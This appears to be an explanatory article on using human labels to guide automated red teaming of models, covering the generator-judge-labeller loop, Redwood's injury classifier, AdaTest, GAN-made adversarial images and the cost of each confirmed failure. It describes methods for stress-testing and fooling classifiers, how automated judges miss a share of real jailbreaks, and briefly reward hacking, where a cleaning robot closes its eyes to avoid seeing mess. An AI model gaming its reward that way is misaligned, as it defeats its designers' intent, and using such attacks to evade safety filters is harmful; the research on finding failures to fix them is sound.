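# Using human labels to guide automated generation of adversarial test inputs

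## What the method is and the problem it answers

Adversarial testing is the search for inputs that make a machine-learning model fail, usually so that its developers can fix the fault before users encounter it. Researchers who work on language models often call it red teaming. People can write the test inputs themselves, or they can have a second model write thousands of inputs and only read the results and mark the failures. Most of the research is now on automated approaches. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, collected 228 works on red teaming AI systems, of which 190 were on automated approaches and 38 were manual exercises. Some automated setups also use a model to mark the results, and someone then has to check whether the marks are right. Checking them requires human labels, which take time and money to collect, so the practical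 problem is how to get the most out of a limited number of labels.

The method involves three models and a group of human labellers. The *target* is the model under test. It may be a classifier, which sometimes puts inputs in the wrong category, or a generative model, which sometimes produces harmful or false text or images. The *generator* writes the test inputs. The *human labellers* say whether a result is a failure. The *judge* is a model trained to predict what the labellers would say, so that a search can score a million inputs without a person reading each one.

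### The loop

A *candidate* is a generated input that no person has labelled yet, together with the target's response if there is one. One round of the process goes like this:

1. The generator writes a batch of candidates, and the target runs on each.
2. A filter cuts the batch down to the candidates most worth a person's time. The filter may be the judge's score, the target's own score or a simple rule.
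3. People label what remains. A candidate that they mark as a failure becomes a *confirmed failure*, and the share of labelled candidates that end up this way is the *yield*.
4. The developers use the new labels to retrain the judge, the target or both.
5. The generator starts again, now working against the updated models.

Retraining here mostly means fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specific dataset after a model has learned from a large, general one. Developers can also train the generator by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of output with higher rewards more likely.

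Real projects often leave a step out. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot, then used a classifier r(x, y) to score whether the reply y to question x was offensive. In one variant, they used that score as the reward, training the generator to maximise its expected value, E[r(x, y)]. This covers steps 1 and 2, with the classifier as the judge, but no human labels anything inside the loop.

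### What counts as a failure

Suppose a classifier f should flag texts that have some property. Write f(x) = 1 if it flags the text x and f(x) = 0 if it lets x through, and write h(x) = 1 if people say that x has the property. A failure is an input with h(x) = 1 and f(x) = 0. For example, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at the research group Redwood Research that trained a filter for a story-writing model. A failure in that project was a passage that the filter passed as safe even though someone gets hurt in it. A computer can check whether f(x) = 0, so people only need to judge whether x has the property.

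This kind of error is a false negative, a real case that the classifier misses. A false positive is a false alarm, with h(x) = 0 and f(x) = 1. Safety researchers mostly look for false negatives, but the method can find either kind of error. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) asked people to look for false positives, in this case harmless political statements that a toxicity filter would flag.

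Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no. The classification threshold is the score above which the developer treats the answer as yes. In Google's teaching example, a model gives an email a 75% likelihood of being spam, and the developer decides how high that likelihood must be before the email goes to the spam folder. Whether an input is a failure therefore depends partly on the threshold. A text that scores 0.04 gets past a filter with a threshold of 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would catch it but also cause more false alarms.

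When the target is a generative model, a failure is an input x whose output y people label as bad, h(x, y) = 1, because the model gives no verdict for a label to contradict. Such models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a bad answer once and a decent one the next time. Strictly, then, the label applies to the pair (x, y).

The judge J is an estimate of h, and it produces both false positives and false negatives. Perez and colleagues point out that false negatives are worse because the failures go unnoticed, whereas a judge with many false positives can still find candidates for people to check. Lowering the judge's threshold catches some of these missed failures but also gives people more false alarms to read.

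For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), members of the research team labelled 600 attempted jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model produce what its safety training should make it refuse. An automated setup of three evaluators agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of them. Its false-positive rate was 2.3%, but its false-negative rate, the share of real jailbreaks it missed, was 23.6% overall and a third in biology. The three overall figures imply that the sample contained roughly 245 real jailbreaks, and that the evaluators missed about 58 of them and raised about 8 false alarms. If a setup like that did the filtering in step 2, people would never see almost a quarter of the failures that the generator had found.

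Other judges do better on other material. In *ARES* (2026), three annotators checked a judge on 100 sampled outputs and agreed with all of its "safe" verdicts and 96.0% of its "unsafe" ones, though the safe outputs were outright refusals, which are easy to recognise. Developers often try to make a judge steadier with an ensemble, which combines the scores of several models trained for the same task. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), Casper, Lin and colleagues trained an ensemble of five classifiers on human labels for this purpose.

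### Why people have to do the labelling

A few lines of code can detect some failures, such as a chatbot printing a social security number, and Perez and colleagues give this check as an example of a judge. No such program exists for "describes an injury", because a sentence can describe one without any word for blood or pain, or mention blood when no one is hurt. The same is true of "offensive", "misleading" and most of what developers worry about.

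Daniel Ziegler, who led the Redwood project, argued against replacing the human labelers with another model in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. If you had a model that could tell whether a text still describes an injury, he said, you should have used it as your classifier in the first place. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about testing generative models. If a tool can already identify bad outputs efficiently, developers can use it to filter those outputs or the training data, and searching for failures adds little.

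Both arguments assume that the better model can be run on every output, but that may be too slow or expensive. Ziegler and colleagues observe that a developer might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training but could never do so for hundreds of millions in deployment. A very large model could likewise be practical for testing but not for filtering every output in deployment. It would then make sense to use it as a judge during testing, even though it is not the deployed filter. Developers would still need human labels to establish that its verdicts match people's on the kind of input the search finds.

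### Where the idea came from

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) worried about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way that its designers did not intend. In their running example, a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess closes its eyes. A fixed reward function cannot respond to such tricks, so they suggested making it an agent that searches for situations which the system rates as high reward and a human labels as low. This is already a search for inputs where h and the model's verdict differ. They added that the checking agent has to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks.

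A later section of the same paper suggests how to judge a system's behavior with limited human evaluation. Human evaluation is too expensive to use on every training episode, so the system would receive the true reward for only a small fraction of episodes and learn to predict it for the rest. It might also select which episodes humans evaluate. The paper did not test these suggestions experimentally.

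Most research on adversarial examples avoided the need for new labels. Researchers took a labelled photograph, changed each pixel by too little for the eye to notice, and assumed that the label still held. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) removed the limit on how much an input could change. They proposed a contest in which defenders submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers, who get the model's full code and weights, may submit any image. Because the image doesn't have to be close to a labelled one, its label can't be assumed, and human judges have to look at every submission. An attack succeeds only if all the judges agree that the image is clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle, and the model confidently classifies it as the other.

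The rules limited each team to ten attacks a day, and the stated reason was that people had to evaluate them. The unanimity requirement made h very trustworthy by discarding every image that anyone found unclear. That works for birds and bicycles, but it would probably discard many of the cases that matter when the property is "harmful".

In the same year Song and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, put all four parties together. Their generator G turns a string of random numbers z into an image of a chosen class y. As *AT-GAN* (2019) sets out the procedure, the search looks near a starting point for a z that makes

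λ log C(y | G(z)) + log f(y′ | G(z))

as large as possible, where f is the target, y′ is the wrong class that f finds likeliest, C is a separate classifier and λ sets the balance between the two terms. C is the judge here: it has to go on seeing the intended class while f is fooled. But an image can satisfy C and still not look like anything to a human eye, so Song and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label every image by hand.

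### Three ways to divide the work

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides red teaming into manual, automated and mixed methods. A mixed campaign might start with prompts that people wrote and use a model to generate more from them. These categories depend mainly on who writes the prompts. Asking which tasks people still do is more useful for understanding the cost and quality of human labels.

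People can both write the test inputs and judge the results. The best-documented case is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study at the AI company Anthropic that collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker held an open-ended conversation with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At every turn the worker chose the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 each. About 35% of attacks were successful by the workers' own ratings, so at those rates each success would cost very roughly $4 to $5 in wages.

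The results depended heavily on a few people, with about 50 workers producing some 80% of the attacks. Some workers reused a template, repeatedly asking for an insulting term starting with a given letter for some group, as a crude generator would. Nobody asked the models to write malicious code, although they had trained partly on code, and the researchers' informal testing found role-play attacks that the released dataset lacks.

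Ganguli and colleagues also had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement was poor to fair. When each conversation's author was counted with the reviewers, Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 after the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Leaving the author out raised agreement somewhat, to 0.55 at best. Plausibly, people who have just spent several turns trying to break a model grade it less neutrally, which would slightly favour separating writing from labelling. The researchers also called fully manual work expensive and possibly slow at scale.

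People can also write test inputs with a model's help. For *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) gave trivia enthusiasts an interface that showed a question-answering system's guesses as they typed and highlighted the words that drove each guess. One writer saw that the system identified Brahms from an archivist's name. When the writer replaced the name with the man's job, the system guessed Chopin. In total, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. Wallace and colleagues justified using human writers on grounds of quality, noting that generated examples need human checking anyway and that an automatic paraphraser they tried on such questions gave a valid result only 3% of the time.

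That last objection became weaker four years later, when Ribeiro and Lundberg used GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, to propose tests and left people mostly to accept or reject them. Their tool, AdaTest, prompts GPT-3 with a few existing tests, collects between 25 and 150 new ones, runs them through the target model, and shows the user the most likely failures. Tests that the user accepts go into the next prompt. On a commercial sentiment classifier, AdaTest soon found that "I am a racial minority" was rated as negative. It also proposed a test in which "I'm tired of being silenced" should not count as negative. The classifier is right about that sentence, so the user has to recognize that the test is wrong. The method can tolerate many such mistakes by the generator, so long as a reasonable fraction of the top-ranked tests are valid.

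Even here, people do slightly more than label tests. AdaTest's users also sort them into topics, and in any automated setup someone writes the generator's instructions. Feffer and colleagues measured the effect of those instructions by comparing 45 versions with the same attacking model and search procedure, in 22,500 attacks on five targets. Instructions that included examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and instructions that defined harm were associated with lower ones.

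## Producing candidates and choosing which ones people see

The loop can work without a trained judge. The developer runs every candidate through the target, discards the ones that can't be failures, and has people label the rest. Redwood Research did this in one round of its injury-filter project.

### Paraphrasing known failures

In Redwood's system, a language model trained on fan fiction received three sentences of a story (the prompt) and wrote the next one (the completion). A classifier scored the completion, and if the score was too high, the system discarded the completion and drew another. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to count a completion as injurious if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury in the prompt was worse than it had seemed. A bruise or a cut was the minimum, and illness and death counted too. Labellers could answer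 yes, no or unsure, and the researchers treated "unsure" as yes in training.

Labellers found injuries in only 2.4% of 100,033 snippets (a prompt plus its completion) that the researchers sampled without looking for violence. The researchers therefore used hand-written rules to search the story archive for examples to train the first classifier. One rule selected passages that contained "sliced" and a weapon such as "sword" but no food word such as "bread". Of the 166,210 snippets in the resulting training set, 10% contained injuries.

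Contractors then attacked that classifier by hand. A web page showed them the classifier's score for what they had written, and they could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it contained an injury. Some successful attacks never name the injury. In one from a later round, a character insists that he is fine, and someone tells him to look at his hand. He asks what about it, and the completion, "It's your only one!", implies that he has lost the other.

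The hand-written snippets became the seeds for the paraphrase round, which went as follows:

1. The researchers gave GPT-3 a seed, after several worked examples of paraphrasing. The instructions were to change the names and details, keep the key events and preserve any injury that the last sentence implied. In one of the examples, a man who leaps out of the water and attacks with a machete turns into a man who jumps a fence and stabs someone.
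2. They ran the classifier on every paraphrase and discarded the ones that it flagged as injurious.
3. They kept sampling until 5 to 10 paraphrases of each seed had got past the classifier.
4. People labelled these, and the researchers added them to the training data, injurious or not.

Step 4 needs people because a paraphrase can easily leave out the injury. Ziegler told AXRP that the round produced data quickly because checking a snippet takes much less time than writing one.

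The table compares the result with two sets of human-written snippets. For the tool-assisted rewrites, contractors started from an injurious snippet and edited it until the classifier's score dropped. Their software highlighted the words that most affected the score and listed possible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower it. The values in the last column come from multiplication.

| Source | Training snippets | Labelled injurious | Approximate number of failures |
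|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | 2,600 |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% | 3,000 |

The paraphrases had the lowest yield, but they still added almost four times as many failures as the hand-written set contained.

The 46% is surprising, since contractors were supposed to submit only snippets they believed were injurious. Ziegler and colleagues mention that contractors tended to write borderline or ambiguous examples, which may explain the figure. Whatever the cause, attacks that people write also need labels.

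Only 46% of the hand-written snippets had an injury, which may partly explain why only 21% of the paraphrases did. There are 8.4 times as many paraphrases as hand-written snippets, about what one would expect if GPT-3 paraphrased every hand-written snippet, including those that labellers had rejected. If so, more than half of the seeds had no injury to preserve, and the yield from the rest was probably closer to 45%.

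### What the filter does to the yield

Discarding the flagged paraphrases doesn't lose any failures, because a text that the classifier flags can't be a false negative.

The filter does remove most of the injurious texts, though. Suppose GPT-3 writes 1,000 paraphrases, 800 of which still describe an injury, and the classifier catches 90% of injuries and wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts. It will flag 720 injurious paraphrases and 20 harmless ones. That leaves 260 for people to read, of which 80 are classifier failures, a yield of 31%. Labellers would see mostly harmless text even though most of the paraphrases GPT-3 wrote describe an injury. Without the filter, they would have to read all 1,000 to find the same 80 failures, a yield of 8%.

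More generally, let p be the share of candidates that really have the property, m the share of those that the target misses, and k the share of harmless candidates that the target correctly passes. Then

yield = pm / (pm + (1 − p)k).

In the example, p = 0.8, m = 0.1 and k = 0.9. If retraining cuts m to 0.01 and nothing else changes, people read 188 paraphrases to find 8 failures, and the yield drops to about 4%. So a low yield can mean either that the generator is bad or that the target is good.

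Seeds help mainly by raising m, because the classifier is more likely to miss a text that resembles one it has already missed. In the unselected test snippets, the first classifier missed only 2 of the 2,447 injuries, while flagging about a quarter of the harmless snippets. Someone who labelled everything it let through would have read roughly 73,000 snippets to find those two failures. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of seeds, because the test used a much stricter threshold (about 0.002, against 0.05 when collecting attacks). Collecting at the looser threshold gives people more failures to find, but the final filter would have blocked some of them anyway.

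### Suggestions that a user accepts or rejects

Redwood chose its seeds before the paraphrasing began. In AdaTest, the GPT-3-based testing tool by Ribeiro and Lundberg, the seeds change every time the user accepts a suggestion. Each prompt to GPT-3 contains seven tests by default. The tool picks them from the user's current topic with some randomness, favouring tests that the target fails badly and tests that differ from one another. It tends to put the worst failures last, where they most influence what GPT-3 writes next. If a topic has too few tests, the tool adds some from neighbouring topics.

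AdaTest also filters differently, because its suggestions include near misses, which can lead to failures. One user, looking for negative restaurant reviews that a sentiment classifier would call positive, started from "This is not good", which the classifier scored 0 for "positive". The user then accepted suggestions about pizza (0.28) and Thai escargot (0.6), and finally "I didn't think the eggs were very good" (0.94). Redwood's filter would have discarded the early steps, since the classifier got them right.

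Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with two alternatives. Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool in which users write templates for tests. Twenty-four people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they wrote tests alone. The second group always worked alone first, so practice may account for some of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg put a loose upper limit of 2.5 times on that effect.

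The suggestions also led users to different kinds of failure. A bilingual speaker spent 20 minutes looking for gender errors in English-to-Portuguese translation, part of the time with AdaTest and part without. Without AdaTest, the speaker combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and jobs, and found 4 errors. With AdaTest, the speaker found 32 errors, covering 30 subjects and 27 predicates. This was only one person, but the pattern fits what the experts did.

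Tests collected against one model can also be seeds for testing another. Ribeiro and Lundberg collected tests against Microsoft's sentiment classifier, then ran them on Google's. Most topics exposed failures immediately, and the immigration topic did so after one round of new suggestions.

AdaTest users can't describe to GPT-3 the tests they want. They can only give it examples, and it may generalize from the wrong similarity. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) built AdaTest++, which adds a box for typing requests, such as one for sentences about friendship. They also watched six researchers who study algorithmic harms use a prototype, and turned their tactics into reusable prompts. One researcher noticed that the classifier rated "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it would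 misclassify any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. One of the reusable prompts lets users test a guess like this by specifying the structure of the sentence and having GPT-3 fill in the rest.

Six employees of a technology company then tried AdaTest++ for half an hour each. The three who tested a commercial sentiment classifier saved an average of 27.6 failures, and the three who tested a question-answering bot saved an average of 19.6. GPT-3 wrote 80% of the failures in the first task and just under two thirds in the second, and the users wrote the rest. Overall, users saved 0.83 failures per minute, within the range of 0.6 to 2 from earlier AdaTest studies, although those studies gave users a narrower topic and some tests to start from. Nobody used the original AdaTest for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the additions helped.

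Failures made up about half of the saved tests in the first task and about 40% in the second. These shares aren't comparable with Redwood's yields, because users don't save every suggestion they read.

AdaTest++ also has a "Not Sure" label, which users of the bot gave to an average of 6.3 tests each. In one of these tests, the bot named the Alps as the most popular place for a skiing vacation. Whether that is a failure depends on what the bot is for, and its developers hadn't decided.

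Software testers have started working in a similar way. The practitioners interviewed for *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (2025) treat model-written test cases for ordinary programs as drafts to review and extend. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, includes supplying missing context, correcting a test's expected result and maintaining the test afterwards in the human effort. This work goes beyond labelling, and AdaTest users do the same kind of work when they repair a suggestion instead of rejecting it.

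### Images with an intended label

With images, the developer can ask the generator for a particular class, such as a handwritten 7. If the target classifies the image as a 1, either the target is wrong or the generator has drawn a bad 7, and someone has to look at the image to find out which.

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. They first trained the GAN normally on handwritten digits, then continued with an extra reward for images that the target misclassified. When this reward was applied at every step, the target misclassified nearly every image, but the images became visibly unrealistic and might no longer show the intended digit. Dunn and colleagues therefore applied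 the reward at random on about a tenth of the training steps.

The target was a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for most test images, no small change to the pixels can alter its answer. The researchers kept only the generated images that it misclassified and asked Mechanical Turk workers which digit each one showed. Workers saw the intended digit in 80% of the images. The share was 66% without the GAN's extra training, and 90% when the target was an ordinary classifier without the guarantee.

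The yield formula suggests why. An image passes the filter when the target's label differs from the intended one, either because the target misclassified the image or because the generator drew the digit badly. An easily fooled target causes a larger share of these disagreements, so the yield goes up. The extra training also raises the yield, because it steers the generator towards the target's mistakes. Without it, more of the images that pass are badly drawn digits.

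In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song and colleagues made 1,000 images per digit against each of two classifiers with similar guarantees. Five workers labeled each image and could choose "N/A" if it didn't look like any digit. The majority vote confirmed 86.6% of the images made against one classifier and 88.8% of those made against the other.

Confirmation rates were well below average for images intended as a 1. The votes confirmed only 48.3% of those generated against one classifier and 57.3% of those generated against the other, while no other digit fell below 80%. A likely explanation is that a 1 is a single stroke, so changing it enough to fool a classifier often turns it into something else. Worker error probably wasn't the cause, since the workers' majority votes on real digits were right 99.6% of the time.

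Song and colleagues also argued mathematically, under strong assumptions, that when the classifier contradicts the intended label, the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the generator. That was true on average, but for images intended as 1s and tested against the first classifier, the generator was wrong slightly more often. A developer who checked only a small random sample of images might not notice that half the 1s were invalid.

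*How Real Is Real?* (2024) provides a software toolbox for running human evaluations of unrestricted adversarial images.

### Staying near the seeds or going further

Labels are most predictable for inputs close to a known example. For *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), three workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial images of scenes and objects. The majority vote matched the intended label for 99.7% of the images with fine, noise-like changes and 98.7% of those with coarser style changes. At those rates, people could check a sample and accept the rest unchecked.

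The more accurate the target model, the further the search has to move from its starting point. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) took a real image, found the input from which a GAN would produce something close to it, and looked for the nearest other input whose image changed the target's answer. The average distance was 1.24 for a digit classifier with 90% accuracy and 1.61 for one with 99% accuracy. People in a small pilot study thought that fewer of the images for the more accurate classifier looked handwritten (71%, compared with 88%). Zhao and colleagues assume that small moves don't change the true class, but acknowledge that large ones may. So as the target improves, the assumption becomes less reliable and human labels matter more.

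Paraphrasing is also limited to ideas that someone has already had, because GPT-3 is prompted to keep the key events. Redwood's 2,600 confirmed paraphrases are variations on at most 1,492 hand-written snippets, or only about 690 if the injury had to be in the seed. Ziegler said on AXRP that the contractors relied on a handful of strategies and that others would almost certainly have worked. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves with the rewriting tool, they used different tactics and found more blatant injuries that the classifier missed.

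Ziegler also gave a reason to stay close to what the story model would write: strange texts are less relevant if the aim is to catch the injuries that the model really produces. The team considered keeping only snippets that the model might plausibly have written, but decided against it, partly because this would have given the contractors one more constraint.

A generator that is free to write anything doesn't depend on old ideas, but more of its output is useless. Redwood tried to train a language model to write failures from scratch and did not get it to work well. The GANs did much better on handwritten digits, with yields of 80% or more, but digits are an easy case because there are only ten classes and people rarely disagree about them. Those yields are a poor guide to what to expect for "injurious" or "misleading".

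Dunn and colleagues retrained a classifier on 80,000 of their GAN's images, tuned the GAN against the new version, and repeated this for more than 30 rounds. The GAN could still learn to fool the classifier with a large share of its images. The same kind of retraining quickly stopped Song and colleagues' method, in which the generator never changes. But Dunn and colleagues trusted the intended labels in this experiment and didn't have workers check them. In their earlier test, about one intended label in five had been wrong, so some of these apparent successes were probably images that didn't show what they were meant to, and the classifier was being trained on them.

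AdaTest is a compromise between the two approaches. It starts from known tests, but each suggestion the user accepts can move the search a little further from them, and the user rejects any that no longer make sense. Ribeiro and Lundberg gave it to a team whose model identifies tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already tested the model with CheckList and used GPT-3 directly to write extra training data. In an hour with AdaTest, two team members found many new failures, including some in kinds of sentence they had never thought to test, such as "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck."

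## What labelling costs compared with writing

Checking a test input usually takes seconds, while writing one that makes the target fail can take many minutes. But labellers also spend time on candidates that turn out not to be failures, so the price of a label says little by itself. The more useful figure is the cost of one confirmed failure:

cost per confirmed failure = nc / y + g + s

Here n is the number of labels per candidate, c is the price of a label and y is the yield. The other two terms are the cost of generating the candidates, g, and the cost of paying people to write any seeds, s, each divided by the number of confirmed failures.

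When people write the inputs themselves, the main expense is their time, which costs w per failure. If g and s are small, labelling is cheaper than writing when the yield is above nc / w.

### Redwood's figures

Redwood estimated that labelling 30,000 snippets would cost about $10,000, or 33 cents each. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that 0.003% of the story model's completions that passed the first classifier's strict threshold would still contain an injury. Someone labelling these completions at random would therefore need about 30,000 labels, costing about $10,000, to find one failure. The estimated rate is based on only two failures, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.007%. Finding a failure would cost about $5,000 at the upper limit, but the interval also includes the possibility that there are no failures.

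Contractors using the rewriting tool took 13 minutes per failure. Redwood estimated the cost of that time at about $8, or about $37 an hour. The contractors may have earned less, because Redwood hired them through a third party and had no figures for their pay.

Redwood published no price for the paraphrases, but the label price and the yield are enough to calculate one. At a yield of 21%, finding one failure takes about 4.8 labels (1/0.21), which cost $1.60. The table's $12 figure for unaided writing is also calculated, from the $37 hourly rate.

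| Way of finding a failure | Human work per failure | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling random output | 30,000 labels | $10,000 |
| Writing without tools | 20 minutes | $12 |
| Rewriting with tools | 13 minutes | $8 |
| Labelling GPT-3 paraphrases | 4.8 labels | $1.60 |

At these prices, labelling is cheaper than tool-assisted rewriting whenever more than about one candidate in 24 is a failure. The paraphrases' failure rate was well above that, but the $1.60 and $8 figures are not directly comparable.

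The paraphrases only had to score below 0.05, whereas the timed rewrites had to score below about 0.002. Redwood rescaled the scores so that contractors still saw a limit of 0.05. At the stricter limit, the classifier would have caught more of the injurious paraphrases, and the yield would probably have been lower. But the paraphrases had to get past a classifier that had already been trained on the hand-written attacks, while the 13-minute rewrites were written against the original classifier.

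The $1.60 also leaves out the cost of the seeds. If each of the roughly 690 injurious hand-written snippets took 20 minutes, they cost about $8,500, or $3.30 for each of the 2,600 failures among the paraphrases. That is probably too much to count against the paraphrases, because the 20 minutes comes from the stricter threshold and the seeds were also useful as training examples. Even with the full amount included, the total is only about $4.90 per failure.

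The cost also depends on how many labels each snippet gets. Most of Redwood's training snippets received one. For the test sets, two people labelled each snippet and a third settled disagreements, which arose on about 10% of adversarial examples. That averages 2.1 labels per candidate, at which rate a paraphrase failure would cost $3.30, excluding the cost of seeds. Rewrites need checking too, but labellers found an injury in 84% of the rewrites in the test set, so checking adds less than a dollar to the $8.

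None of these corrections makes the paraphrases more expensive than the rewrites, but the paraphrases may still be worse value. A classifier that learns to catch one paraphrase of a snippet may well catch the others, so it surely learns less from 2,600 near-copies of a few hundred ideas than it would from 2,600 separate ideas. Training on the paraphrases did help, since contractors took longer to beat the resulting classifier than the previous version.

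### Writing with and without tools

Redwood's timing experiment compared the original classifier with the one that had been through all three rounds of adversarial training. Contractors attacked each with and without the rewriting tool. The table shows the average time per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier under attack | Without the tool | With the tool |
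|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| Adversarially trained | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Contractors also told Redwood that the work was much more frustrating without the tool.

How much money the tool saves depends on what it is compared with. In its first announcement, Redwood compared the $8 rewrite with the $10,000 cost of random sampling and called it about 1,000 times cheaper. Compared with contractors working without the tool, the more realistic alternative for a developer, the gain was 1.5 times on the original classifier and 1.7 times on the retrained one.

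*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, posting as dmz, 2022) describes most of the contractors' examples as weak. In a typical one, the completion only hints that someone's throat was slit the day before. Redwood had asked contractors to lower the classifier's score as much as they could while keeping an injury in the text, so their examples ended up near the border of what counts as an injury.

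Ziegler's colleague Nate Thomas used the same tool to look for a more blatant failure. He took about 40 minutes to produce a completion in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious. So a borderline failure cost $8, and the blatant failures that a developer would most want to know about probably cost several times as much.

### Suggestions that make writing cheaper

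In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) measured how a generator's help affects the cost of writing. Workers on Mechanical Turk read a passage from Wikipedia, wrote questions about it and marked the answers. They earned a bonus for each valid question that the target question-answering model got wrong. Some workers had a "generative annotation assistant", a language model that suggested questions they could use, edit or ignore.

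The table shows four of the twenty settings. Three of them used an assistant trained on questions that people had written to fool earlier models. The times are medians.

| Help for the worker | Time per question | Share that fooled the target | Time per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 seconds | 1.86% | 81 minutes |
| Suggested questions, most probable first | 54.2 seconds | 3.09% | 41 minutes |
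| Suggested questions, hardest for the target first | 63.9 seconds | 6.30% | 21 minutes |
| The same, with suggested answers | 44.2 seconds | 9.46% | 11 minutes |

Most of the time saved comes from a higher yield of failures. Between the first and last rows, workers became 1.4 times as fast but fooled the target five times as often. The assistant that slowed workers the most offered questions that the target was unsure about. It raised the time per question to 72.1 seconds but cut the time per failure to 30 minutes. The fastest setting, at 37.5 seconds per question, gave workers no model to fool and was among the worst for finding failures, at nearly two and a half hours each.

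Bartolo and colleagues point out that when workers get a suggested answer as well as a suggested question, their job is close to labelling, because they can keep asking for suggestions until a good one appears. Suggesting both reduced the time per failure in five of the six settings where they tried it.

These times cover only the writers' work. Three other workers then checked each question, so a confirmed failure took about 160 further labels at a yield of 1.86%, compared with 32 at 9.46%. Bartolo and colleagues wanted all the questions as training data, but a developer interested only in failures could have people check just the questions that the target got wrong.

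However, the setting that took the least work per failure did not produce the best training data. A model trained on its questions, 9.46% of which had fooled the target, did worse on all three adversarial test sets than one trained on questions from a setting where only 5.63% had.

### What a label costs

The price of a label depends mainly on how long it takes and who does it. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid $416, including the platform's fee, to have 5,000 German TikTok comments checked for hostility towards immigrants. The workers earned £9 an hour. The total comes to 8.3 cents per comment, which Hakimi and colleagues report as the price per label. Some comments went to three or six people, so the workers gave about 8,150 labels in all, at about 5 cents each. The language model GPT-5.2 did the same job for about a tenth of a cent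 per comment.

Redwood's 33 cents was more than six times the TikTok price, but it covered four-sentence passages instead of short comments. Work that needs trained people costs even more. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) reports the pay for RAGTruth, an earlier dataset in which annotators marked hallucinations, or false and unsupported statements, in language models' answers. Two annotators with degrees in relevant subjects read each answer, and each earned $25 an hour. If each took two minutes per answer, which is only a guess, the two labels together would cost $1.67. At the paraphrases' yield of 21%, that would be about $8 per failure, the same as Redwood's tool-assisted rewrites.

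Software testers have studied the effort of labelling for longer than AI researchers have. They call whatever decides whether a program's output is correct an "oracle", and they call the effort required when a person does this the "human oracle cost". *Search-Based Generation of Human Readable Test Data* (Afshan, 2013) divides this cost into the number of test cases that people have to check and the difficulty of reading each one, which affects c in the formula.

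Afshan, McMinn and Stevenson (2013), in *Evolving Readable String Test Inputs Using a Natural Language Model*, tried to make test inputs easier to read. A conventional test generator searches for any string that makes the program run a particular branch of its code, and often produces something like "#qp}^bkJ'; ir9". After finding such a string, their generator kept changing it to look more like English, as long as it still reached the branch. It scored the strings with a simple model of which letters follow which, trained on *Moby-Dick*. The results were hardly words ("inererof yo" is one), but people could at least read them.

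In the experiment in Afshan's thesis, crowdworkers read a description of a short Java method and worked out what it should return for a given string. More readable strings were significantly faster to check for 10 of the 17 methods. Accuracy was significantly better for three methods and not significantly worse for any. For a method that removes underscores from a string and capitalises the letter after each, workers took an average of 16.4 seconds with the more readable strings, compared with 33.6 seconds with the less readable ones, and gave correct answers 90% of the time rather than 59%. Each correct answer therefore took about a third as much time. The more readable strings were about as good as the others at exposing bugs that the researchers had planted in copies of the programs.

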